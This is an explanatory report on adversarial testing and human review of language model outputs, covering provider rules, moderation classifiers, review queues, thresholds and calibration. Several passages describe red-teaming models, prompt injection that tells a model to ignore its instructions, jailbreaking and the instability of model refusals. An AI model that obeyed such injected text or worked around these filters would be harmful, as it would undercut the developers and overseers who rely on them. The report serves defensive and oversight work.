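# Human review and adversarial testing of language model outputs: what providers recommend and what the practices catch

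## The two practices and where they sit in a language model product

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in reply to the text it receives. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, train such models and sell access to them over the internet. This report calls these companies providers. Developers are the businesses that pay for this access and use it to build products, such as a customer service chatbot or a tool that summarises medical notes.

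A language model product will sometimes produce false, abusive or dangerous text, and its developer can rarely predict which outputs will be bad. Two practices deal with this. In adversarial testing, usually called red teaming, testers try to make the product produce harmful or unintended outputs, so that the developer learns of a weakness before a customer or an attacker does. In human review, a person reads outputs and decides whether they are acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends both.

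### One request, from the user to the use

A hypothetical clinic uses a model to help answer patients' questions on its website. One patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together.

1. The clinic's application receives the question and wraps it in more text, such as standing instructions about tone and scope and perhaps a passage from the clinic's own leaflets. The whole bundle is the prompt.
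2. The application sends the prompt to the provider's service. There a moderation classifier, a separate model that scores text for the likelihood that it breaks a content rule, scores the prompt.
3. The model generates an output.
4. A classifier scores the output too. If the score lies above a set threshold, the service blocks the output, or attaches a warning for the application to act on.
5. The application receives what is left. It may run a filter of its own, and then it either shows the answer to the patient or puts it in front of a nurse, who decides whether to send it.
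6. The patient takes the medicines, or doesn't.
7. A record may stay behind, which the clinic or the provider can examine later.

The filters at steps 2 and 4 are usually on by default. For Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells models, *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check both prompt and output for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rate each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default setting filters text rated medium or high and lets text rated low through. An agent, a system in which the model also operates other software, can go wrong in more places, and Microsoft also offers checks on the action that the agent proposes to send to a tool and on what the tool sends back.

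Adversarial testing happens away from live traffic. The testers play the patient at step 1, or send prompts straight to the model, before release and again whenever someone changes the model, the instructions or the filters. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises testing both the model with its safety system and the finished application, with and without the developer's own protections. It also recommends using the real user interface as far as possible. Testing at both levels matters in the clinic's case because a model that behaves well on its own may behave differently once its prompt contains the clinic's instructions and an out-of-date leaflet.

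Human review mostly applies to the running product. It can happen at step 5, before anyone uses the output, or after step 6, when someone has already used it.

### Four jobs that share a name

People use "human review" to mean four different jobs, and a developer doing one of them can easily assume it has the protection that another provides.

The nurse at step 5 is doing approval as part of a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person must check the output before it takes effect. That person is usually a member of the developer's staff or the professional using the product. Approval can stop a particular bad answer from reaching a patient, but only if the nurse recognises it as bad. This is why OpenAI wants reviewers to have whatever they need to verify an output, such as the original notes when the application summarises notes. In *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude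 API*, a help page for developers, Anthropic describes its own safety features as "not failsafe" and suggests that a qualified professional review sensitive content before consumers receive it.

In queue work, a moderator employed by the developer or a contractor reviews outputs flagged by a classifier, a rule or a user's complaint. On websites, according to Walk's *Internet Content Moderation 101* (2017), software sorts items into green (fine), yellow (questionable) and red (should not be there), while managers set the boundaries and decide which items people review first. In a chat product, the user normally has the answer within seconds, so the moderator reads it afterwards, perhaps long afterwards. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, notes that online services typically have a time lag between referral and review because the volume is large and fluctuates and staff are limited.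 Queue work therefore detects harm and can prevent its repetition, by closing an account or correcting a filter. It prevents the original harm only if the product holds the output back until the moderator has decided.

The provider also runs its own checks for misuse. Microsoft uses algorithms to look for signs of abuse in a developer's traffic. When they find some, Microsoft may have a sample of prompts and outputs reviewed. Other models do this by default, and Microsoft employees do it where necessary. The employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. Except in severe or recurring cases, Microsoft typically lets the developer explain or fix the problem, and it may suspend a developer who does neither. These checks are designed to find abuse, so the clinic cannot rely on them for quality control, such as catching a courteous answer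 that gives the wrong dose.

The last job, labelling, is part of testing. An adversarial test produces many outputs, and someone has to decide which are failures. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* suggests letting classifiers label the outputs and having human raters check the uncertain ones, especially in loosely defined categories such as hate speech. The guide warns that raters may label the same text differently depending on their background and beliefs. Google Research's first evaluations relied on human ratings alone, and they were slow and inconsistent until the team wrote guidelines for the raters. Customers don't see test outputs, so labelling prevents harm only through the repairs that follow from it. If a rater or classifier labels a failure as acceptable, the weakness can reach the released product undetected.

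### Why filters and a single round of tests are not enough

Ordinary software that passes a test today will usually pass it tomorrow, but a language model may not, because it picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how this randomness affects refusals. He put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, using five random starting points at each of four temperatures. Another model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model tested, 18 to 28% of the requests got different kinds of reply across the twenty runs. Even at temperature zero, where the random choice is switched off, 5 to 12% varied, though part of that was inconsistency in the model doing the sorting.

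The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so the same percentages may not hold there. A change from refusal to a partial answer counted as a flip. In the one model that Larsen broke down by topic, responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied. Whatever the exact percentages, a tester can miss a problem even after several tries. If a prompt produces a harmful output one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once will miss the problem 95% of the time, and one who tries it ten times will still miss it about 60% of the time.

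Testers also have to choose which prompts to try, because there are far too many to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows roughly 10^94 strings of twenty words, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the meaningful ones are still too numerous. Google distinguishes openly hostile prompts from ones that look innocent and touch on a sensitive matter such as health or religion, and suggests starting with dozens of hand-written examples per category and expanding them with software. Because these prompts are picked to provoke failures, the results can show that a failure exists but not how often customers will meet it, and Microsoft asks testers to make this clear in their reports. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, compare the exercise to acceptance testing of software, which also never anticipates everything, and conclude that monitoring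 has to continue after release.

Classifiers can score every output, but they make mistakes in both directions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services including those of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, found that the services let through some hate speech against groups and blocked legitimate text.

A handful of terms make such mistakes countable. Suppose that the clinic's product puts out 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful, and that a classifier flags 65 of them (the figures are invented):

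| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful (20 in 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The 49 harmless outputs it flags are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful (16 of 65, or about 25%). A moderator reviewing the flagged outputs will find that about three in four are false alarms, although the classifier flags only 5% of harmless outputs.

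The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an item. Raising it reduces false alarms but causes the classifier to miss more harmful outputs. With a higher threshold, the classifier might flag only 20 outputs, 10 of them harmful, which raises precision to 50% and lowers recall to 50%. The base rate matters just as much, and the developer can't set it. If the same 20 harmful outputs were among 10,000, the original classifier at its original threshold would still catch 16 of them but would also flag 499 harmless ones, so precision would drop to about 3%.

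The table also shows why neither practice replaces the other. A moderator can clear the 49 false positives, but the 4 harmful answers that weren't flagged enter the queue only if a user complains or someone draws a random sample. Adversarial testers can look for harmful answers that the filter misses, but they use their own prompts and don't see what patients are currently typing.

### Where the practices come from

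The review queue comes from social media. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, traces it to volunteers who reported offensive messages in early chat rooms. Around 2009 Facebook had a team of 12 moderators whose rules fitted on one page. From 2010 the company outsourced the work, and by 2020 about 15,000 people, most employed by contractors, were reviewing more than three million items a day that software or users had reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in 2018 that moderators made the wrong decision more than one time in ten.

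A social media post is something a person publishes to others, whereas a chatbot's output is the product's own text, and often only one person reads it. This difference mattered in 2021 for AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Latitude had built on OpenAI's models. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, OpenAI found through monitoring that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories about children, and it demanded immediate action. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude acknowledges that it rushed out a filter, banned some players by mistake and had staff read players' stories, which it says it had to do to stay within OpenAI's rules. A Wired report in the AI Incident Database mentions a false positive in which players got a warning for writing "8-year-old laptop". Players also objected to strangers reading their private fiction. The model had produced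 some of the offending text unprompted, so some people lost their accounts over sentences they hadn't written.

Latitude ended the manual reading in August 2021. AI Dungeon's current guidebook describes a system that generates several candidate replies and delivers one that passes the filter, with no human review of unpublished stories. This protects privacy, but it also means that nobody at the company is in a position to notice if the filter misses something in a private story.

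Red teaming is older. Majumdar and colleagues begin its history with the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency had red teams attack classified computer systems to find weaknesses before adversaries did. Red teaming of language models began in earnest with GPT-4. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, OpenAI began recruiting 41 outside experts in August 2022, who tested the model in several rounds as the company added protections. A year later, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest models at the hacker conference DEF CON.

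Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that the two practices had converged by this point. AI red teams look for much the same things as content moderators (hate speech, self-harm, child abuse), and companies have begun to outsource the work in the same way. In one early project, Anthropic had several hundred crowdworkers provoke a chatbot and judge whether its answers were harmful, so the same people did both the adversarial testing and the labelling. In computer security, where red teaming was used earlier, a team that finds a flaw can usually expect a patch, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that flaws in AI systems are often unpatchable. A developer may therefore know about a weakness it can't remove from the model and have to rely on filters and reviewers to catch the resulting harmful outputs.

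## What model providers recommend and require

Providers give advice on testing and review in their developer guides, and set binding conditions in their usage policies and codes of conduct. A developer who breaks those conditions can lose access to the model. Most of the material on adversarial testing is advice. Human review appears in both kinds of document, and providers mainly require it where an output could affect someone's health, money, job or legal position.

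### OpenAI

In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends red teaming a product with both inputs that represent ordinary use and inputs like those of someone trying to break it. Testers should check whether the product goes off topic and whether a user can redirect it through prompt injection, such as text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. OpenAI also recommends that, wherever possible, a person review outputs before anyone uses them, and calls this especially critical in high-stakes fields and for computer code. It says that reviewers should know the system's limitations, and that users should have an easy way to report problems, such as an email address, which a person monitors and responds to as appropriate.

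Some of the other advice reduces the amount of text that needs checking. For instance, a customer service product can return the best-matching existing help article instead of having the model write a new answer. Staff can check a few hundred articles once, before any customer sees them.

"Wherever possible" lets a developer reasonably argue that review isn't possible in a live chat. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, are firmer and prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". High-stakes actions include any decision, transaction, submission or other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The examples of sensitive areas are critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, safety components of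 products, national security and law enforcement, and migration.

The new version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* replaces the words "high-stakes decisions", used in the October 2025 version, with "actions". The change matters most for agents, because developers can no longer argue that an agent that submits a benefits form or moves money is only carrying out a task and not making a decision.

A separate rule bars developers from building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Developers also may not imply that the AI itself holds credentials. The 2025 wording, which the law firm Baker Donelson quotes in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, prohibited the "provision" of such advice in general. The new text applies more clearly to a company that sells a legal chatbot than to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about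 her own lease. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement", so it's unclear whether the professional has to read each answer or only help design the product.

### Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on human review. Its *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits inputs to its Claude models, including developers, customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service, and end users of products built on it. Anthropic announced the current version on 8 October 2026, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk. That version came into force on 12 November.

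Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone uses it to implement a decision or gives it as advice to an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one for the activity. The reviewer must also have authority to change the recommendation, and remains responsible for its accuracy. A well-trained insurance clerk who can only confirm a refusal therefore doesn't satisfy the rule. The individual must also be told that AI produced the recommendation, though the developer needn't name Claude.

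The requirement applies in eleven areas:

1. **Legal:** advice on a person's rights, obligations or liability, or on a specific legal matter, and documents for the person to sign or file.
2. **Medical:** diagnosis, treatment, medication and dose, and the interpretation of a person's symptoms or test results, including in mental health.
3. **Finance:** personalised recommendations of specific investments, advice on a person's own taxes, and tax returns.
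4. **Credit:** approving or refusing a loan, setting its terms, reducing or closing existing credit, and scoring creditworthiness for these purposes.
5. **Insurance:** underwriting, pricing, claims, coverage and cancellation.
6. **Housing:** rental and purchase applications, the end of a tenancy, eviction and foreclosure.
7. **Employment:** screening and ranking candidates, hiring, promotion, shifts, pay, performance evaluation, discipline and dismissal.
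8. **Education and credentials:** admissions, grading of exams that decide admission, graduation or licensing (except multiple-choice tests), professional licences, and findings of academic misconduct.
9. **Access to healthcare:** triage, waiting-list priority, and eligibility for a treatment or its withdrawal.
10. **Public benefits and essential services:** eligibility, amounts, suspension and termination.
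11. **Legal status and adjudication:** outcomes of civil, administrative and arbitration cases, and immigration, asylum and citizenship status.

Anthropic bans the use of Claude, even with human review, to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice, such as whom to arrest or how long a sentence should be.

Anthropic's exclusions are broad. It doesn't require review for general information that the model doesn't apply to an individual's circumstances, for wellness advice on matters such as sleep and exercise, or for help understanding a decision that a qualified person has already made. It also exempts internal drafts and summaries that aren't the final recommendation, the mechanical application of a fixed rule, and business operations that don't concern a specific individual.

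At the clinic from the previous section, a general explanation of how two medicines interact looks like education. But if the patient then writes "so should I skip tonight's dose?", any direct answer is a recommendation about medication, and a qualified person has to see it first. The clinic must either detect that change mid-conversation or send every answer to the nurse.

A further exemption covers some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual. Where the law permits, the developer's customer can pay an insurance claim, approve coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit without anyone first reviewing the recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover partial approvals, reduced amounts or approvals with conditions. Approving a loan or a rental application still requires review, even though it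 favours the applicant. Anthropic describes the high-risk rules as protection for individuals, which would explain the exemption, since wrongly paying a claim costs the insurer money rather than hurting the claimant.

Anthropic requires human supervision of some physical equipment that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval. The rules cover equipment that can move through shared spaces, apply force that could injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems such as fire suppression, or run an industrial process. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when the connection to Anthropic fails. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce limits such as maximum speed or dose. These rules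 make sense because nobody can approve each movement of a robot arm, and a limit built into the arm works even when the supervisor is too slow. Anthropic exempts household devices that could at worst cause discomfort or inconvenience, equipment that only monitors, laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments, and plans or commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment executes them.

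### How Anthropic's rules changed from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already required human review, but only for businesses giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice. Anthropic banned automated decisions on credit, employment and housing.

In June 2024 Anthropic moved those decisions from the banned list to a new list of high-risk uses that it allowed with review. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explains that organisations use Anthropic's models to help make decisions, some of which have serious consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. The review requirement therefore let Anthropic accept uses that it had previously refused. The practical difference may have been small, since a lender in 2023 could arguably have had Claude prepare a decision that an employee then made.

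Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) required a qualified professional to review decisions about individuals and advice to consumers or the general public in seven areas: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism. Anthropic "strongly encouraged" review of other content in these areas but did not require it.

The next version took effect in September 2025 and narrowed the scope. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) stated that the high-risk rules applied when outputs were consumer-facing and did not apply to dealings between businesses. This left a gap in recruitment. When a software company sells an employer a tool that ranks job applicants, the recruiter reads the ranking but the applicants never see it. The tool could end someone's chance of a job without being consumer-facing in any ordinary sense.

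The current policy no longer has the consumer-facing limit. The high-risk rules now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation, and the employment entry explicitly includes screening and ranking candidates. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes Anthropic's announcement, in which the company describes the update as clarifying its high-risk requirements. For the seller of the recruitment tool, the update is more than a clarification, because the seller could previously have argued that it had no duty to meet those requirements.

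Anthropic loosened the rules in other respects. It removed journalism from the list, so these rules no longer require a journalist to check machine-written news before publication. It also removed the sentence encouraging voluntary review. The reviewer used to have to be a "qualified professional in that field", but can now qualify through experience where the law doesn't require a licence.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

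In its safety guidance for the Gemini API, which gives developers access to its Gemini models, Google writes that "the onus is on developers" to apply the models responsibly. It recommends adversarial testing, manual evaluation of outputs and a monitored channel for user feedback, and says the amount of testing should depend on the use. Its example compares a haiku generator with a tool that helps law firms draft contracts. An error in a contract is worse, but the haiku generator may attract a wider audience and therefore more people who try to abuse it. Google lists human review, in which reviewers can alter or block outputs, as one of several ways to lower the risk. Another is to choose a narrower task. These are recommendations, but developers must comply with Google's terms of service and its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy.

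Microsoft makes much of the same advice mandatory. Under its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (version 2.0, April 2025), customers must ensure that all their applications are tested "thoroughly, continuously" and have appropriate human oversight, so that they can find and correct undesirable behaviour. They must also give users a way to report problems and respond reasonably. They may not let an application make decisions without appropriate oversight if the application could have a consequential effect on someone's legal or financial position, job opportunities or human rights, or could cause physical or psychological harm. Customers who build autonomous systems must give people the means to monitor the system's actions and intervene, especially when an action is irreversible. The earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required human oversight only "as appropriate for the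 application and circumstances", whereas the new code requires appropriate oversight for every application.

Microsoft goes further in its transparency note on the OpenAI models it hosts, advising customers to avoid some uses, such as diagnosing patients or affecting someone's access to credit or housing. It adds that meaningful human review can reduce the risk in these cases, which in practice gives customers a way to go ahead. For ordinary writing tools, it advises developers only to consider reminding users to check a text before sharing it widely. Such a reminder makes the user the reviewer, and the developer can't tell whether the user read the text.

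Microsoft's most concrete testing requirement concerns copyright. The company promises to defend customers against certain claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, customers whose products have configurable safety systems keep this protection only if they have used red teaming or an equivalent method to test for the reproduction of other people's material, and have dealt with any significant continuing problem. They must keep a report of the results and give it to Microsoft if they ask for a defence. Customers have a direct reason to comply because losing the defence could be expensive. The requirement does not address other harms, such as a patient getting the wrong dose.

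Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to models. AWS requires customers who use its AI services for consequential decisions to evaluate the risks and have appropriate human oversight and testing. Its examples include medical diagnosis, hiring and firing, lending, and legal, financial or medical advice. Customers must provide information about their use and compliance when AWS asks. They may also have to follow the model developer's rules. For example, a bank that runs Claude through AWS must also follow Anthropic's.

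### The rules side by side

| Provider and practice | Status | Who is bound | When | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: red teaming and review of outputs | Advised | Nobody; addressed to developers | Review before use; no schedule for testing | None |
| OpenAI: review of high-stakes actions | Required | All users of its services | No action without review | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right of appeal |
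| Anthropic: review by a qualified person | Required | Anyone making a high-risk recommendation | Before delivery or implementation | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination |
| Anthropic: human control of equipment | Required | Anyone connecting Claude to dangerous equipment that acts without approval | Throughout operation | As above |
| Google: adversarial testing, user feedback | Advised | Nobody; addressed to Gemini developers | Testing before launch, repeated after changes; feedback afterwards | None for the advice itself |
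| Microsoft: testing and human oversight | Required | All customers of its AI services | Continuously | Loss of access at Microsoft's discretion |
| Microsoft: testing for copied material | Condition of legal protection | Customers with configurable products who want the protection | Before a claim, with a report kept | No defence against the claim |
| AWS: oversight and testing | Required | Customers making consequential decisions | No time given | AWS can ask for information on compliance |

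### What the guidance leaves open

The providers supply almost none of the numbers a developer needs to comply. For example, they say little about coverage, the share of outputs that a person reviews. Anthropic in effect requires 100% coverage for high-risk recommendations, apart from favourable decisions. For other outputs, neither Anthropic nor the other providers set a rate. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" in Microsoft's code could mean reviewing every output or one in ten thousand.

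AWS's advice page *Responsible AI* recommends keeping human oversight effective as systems grow, but gives no ratio of reviewers to outputs. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* advises customers to block newly discovered problems as close to real time as possible and to estimate how long they would need to respond to an incident, but sets no deadline for responding.

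No provider sets a standard for reviewers' accuracy. Suppose one nurse at a clinic spends five minutes checking each answer against the patient's record, while another approves an answer every four seconds. Both can have the same training and the same authority to make changes. The only word in Anthropic's policy that separates them is "meaningfully", which Anthropic doesn't define. The clinic could test its nurses by mixing answers with known errors into their work, but no provider requires this.

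Microsoft comes closest to giving a rule on when to stop testing. It suggests that developers keep checking a small set of examples by hand until the harm no longer appears, and then automate the measurement. But finding no failures in a small set proves little. If 100 test prompts produce no harmful output, the true rate for such prompts could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a product would produce 300 harmful outputs a day from 10,000 similar prompts. Google suggests that developers decide on minimum acceptable results before they start, which at least prevents them from lowering the standard afterwards, but it lets them choose the standard.

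Providers don't always make clear how far a developer may go in testing. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, but defines neither. Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's restrictions, without its prior authorisation. Yet a developer who follows the advice to red team a product will try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI presumably doesn't regard tests that it recommends as unsolicited, but a cautious developer would want this in writing. Microsoft gives customers written permission to generate otherwise prohibited content to evaluate and test its generative AI services, if they follow its rules for security testing and use the results only for internal evaluation and reporting.

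Marks & Clerk also asks whether contract terms are enough or whether governments need to regulate. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) will require the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act calls the maker of such a system its "provider", a term that can include a business this report calls a developer. Article 14 is no more exact about coverage or reviewer accuracy than the companies' policies are, except that at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before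 anyone acts on it, subject to some exemptions for police and border authorities. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

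### Who should bear the burden

The argument for leaving these choices to developers is that risk depends on how the model is used. Microsoft points out that a tool for summarising text carries more risk with doctors' notes than with online articles, even though the model does the same job. The provider usually can't tell whether a nurse will read an output before the patient does. If it set a fixed sampling rate high enough for a clinic, that rate would be wasteful for a haiku generator. A hospital also employs people who can recognise a wrong dose, while a model provider would have to hire such experts for every field in which its customers work.

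The provider trained the model and can study its failures across many customers, and only the provider can retrain it. Microsoft's transparency note warns that GPT-5.4 is more likely than earlier versions to produce explicit content and to include harmful content in summaries. Microsoft recommends that customers evaluate their filter settings before launch and monitor the product afterwards. The warning is useful, but it includes no figures, so each customer has to work out separately, at its own expense, how often the problems occur. This is hardest on small companies, which may have no specialists. Marks & Clerk notes that a business with a public chatbot may also have to answer to Anthropic for what its users do.

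OpenAI's changelog offers some support for the view that the burden of reviewing products before launch has shifted to developers. Developers once had to submit their applications to OpenAI's App Review process and wait for approval. In October 2022 OpenAI dropped the wait for those who complied with its policies, and in November it replaced application registration with automated and manual monitoring for violations. Checking every product before launch would probably have become impractical as the number of developers grew, but the change left developers as the only people who routinely examine a product before the public uses it.

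Providers tend to describe responsibility for safety as shared. Anthropic calls its business partners "a second line of defense" and says it expects them to hold it accountable when its safety features fail. Microsoft accepts part of the responsibility for model design and tuning on services such as Azure AI, and leaves review processes to the customer. A provider can cut off a developer who fails to review outputs, but the usage policies include no penalty for a provider whose filter lets a harmful answer through.

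The argument from context is partly convincing, because the clinic is better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic to decide who should review its answers and which mistakes would be dangerous. But the argument doesn't explain why the clinic should decide without knowing how often the model gives wrong medical answers or how many of them the default filters miss. The clinic needs these figures to judge whether one nurse is enough, and the provider is much better placed to measure them, at least for typical medical questions.

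## How outputs are selected for human review

Where a provider's rules don't require a person to check every output, the developer chooses which ones people read. Reviewers can't correct outputs they don't see, so how the developer selects outputs limits which errors review can catch.

### Five routes into the queue

A moderation classifier can score every output, including harmful ones that no user noticed, but only for the kinds of harm it was built to detect. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free moderation model, lists 13 categories covering harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None covers a wrong dose, so if the clinic's product wrongly told a patient to double her tablets, the answer would probably score near zero in every category. The classifier can also flag a refusal because it discusses the harmful subject.

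Fixed rules can fill some of these gaps. The clinic could send the nurse every answer that contains both a medicine's name and an amount. That rule is consistent and easy to explain, but it matches words rather than meaning, so it would miss "take one more than usual". Rules also produce false matches. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) applied word lists to users' messages in chatbot logs, and many false matches came from long messages containing pasted books, fiction or code. A check for such messages removed 22 to 25% of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual content.

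User reports can reveal harm that existing categories and rules don't cover, but only if the user recognises the harm and wants to report it. A patient who receives a wrong dose usually doesn't know it's wrong, and someone who asked for instructions to make a weapon has no reason to report them. Many reports also concern harmless content.

Account-level signals help reviewers find misuse that shows only across many requests, such as forty slightly different questions about the same poison. OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, such as a scrambled version of the username, to each request so they can trace activity to one user. If the clinic's visitors don't log in, the clinic can send only a session identifier, and a person who returns the next day looks like a new user. These signals also do little to help reviewers find a single bad answer given to an honest patient.

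Only random sampling shows how much harm the classifier misses. Complaints may supply examples of missed harm, but they don't give a rate. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) uses the term "selective sampling" for the underlying problem, which is that people review only what the algorithm sends them. If their decisions then train the classifier, it learns little about the harm it overlooked.

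Suppose the clinic's product writes 100,000 answers in a month, and the classifier performs as in the earlier example. A moderator reviews the 6,500 flagged answers and finds 1,600 harmful ones. She also reads 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers and finds 4 harmful ones. At that rate, the classifier would have missed about 370 harmful answers among all 93,500 unflagged ones, for a recall of about 81%. Because this estimate is based on only four harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 63% to 94%. Random samples are even less useful for very rare harm. If one answer in 100,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including it.

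### From a text to a decision

OpenAI's moderation model takes a text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus an overall flag. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it doesn't. OpenAI suggests using the scores for purposes such as sending items to a review queue, and advises against using them to block items automatically.

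If a product displays its answer word by word, the moderation scores arrive only after the answer is complete, so a developer who wants to hold back harmful answers must give up the live display. The moderation step can also fail and return an error, and the developer must then decide whether to release the unscored answer.

A common design releases outputs that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a person. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) uses this design for legal texts and lets auditors adjust both thresholds.

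Each category may need its own pair of thresholds because classifiers are better at some categories than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 0.95 for sexual content, 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment. OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024 and published the document in June 2026.

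Some services don't give developers enough information to set their own thresholds. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of moderation tools, notes that many commercial ones, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return no explicit score for how likely a text is to be unsafe. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes filters that developers can set to block at low, medium or high levels of probability, severity or both. An output with a small chance of causing grave harm may deserve more attention from reviewers than one that is certain to be mildly insulting.

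### When a review is worth its cost

The right thresholds depend on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an output is harmful, *M* the cost of releasing a harmful output, *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one, and *c* the cost of a review, including the delay. Assume that the reviewer is always right, which real reviewers are not. The average cost of each choice is then:

- **Release:** *pM*, because releasing the output costs *M* if it is harmful and nothing if it isn't.
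- **Block:** (1 − *p*)*B*, because blocking is a mistake only if the output is harmless.
- **Review:** *c*, whatever the output turns out to be.

Review is the cheapest choice when *c* is less than both *pM* and (1 − *p*)*B*. Solving for *p* gives the two thresholds:

*c*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*B*

With *M* = 100, *B* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the developer should review outputs with a probability of harm between 0.5% and 50%. Three outputs show how the choice changes:

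| Probability of harm | Cost of releasing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.998 | 0.50 | Release |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Review |
| 80% | 80.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Block |

Without reviewers, the developer should block every answer with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, the point at which releasing and blocking are equally bad on average. Adding reviewers therefore mainly allows the release of harmless answers in the 1% to 50% range that the system would otherwise have blocked. Reviewers also stop some harmful answers that the system would have released, but only in the 0.5% to 1% range.

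Because the cost of blocking is so low in this example, a review that costs 0.99 or more is never worthwhile, even though releasing a harmful answer costs 100. If leaving a patient without an answer were more serious, with *B* = 10, the upper threshold would rise to 95%. For a haiku generator with *M* = 2 and *B* = 1, the review range would shrink to between 25% and 50%. The costs are the developer's own estimates, and a provider's rules can override the result. For example, Anthropic's review requirement for advice about a patient's dose applies however low *p* is.

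### Why scores need calibration

The rule requires probabilities, but a score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% chance of harm. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the outputs that score 0.3 are harmful. To check this, a developer can group outputs by score, have people label a random sample from each group, and compare the share labeled harmful with the group's scores. If 6% of the sampled outputs scoring around 0.02 are harmful, the developer should treat a score of 0.02 as a 6% chance of harm.

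Calibration on one set of texts may not carry over to another. About 25% of the clinic classifier's flags are correct, but 94% would be on a test set in which half the items are harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that when language models grade outputs, the probability that a verdict is correct also changes with the base rate. The developer should therefore calibrate on a sample of its own traffic and recalibrate when that traffic changes. OpenAI warns that upgrades to its moderation model may also require recalibration.

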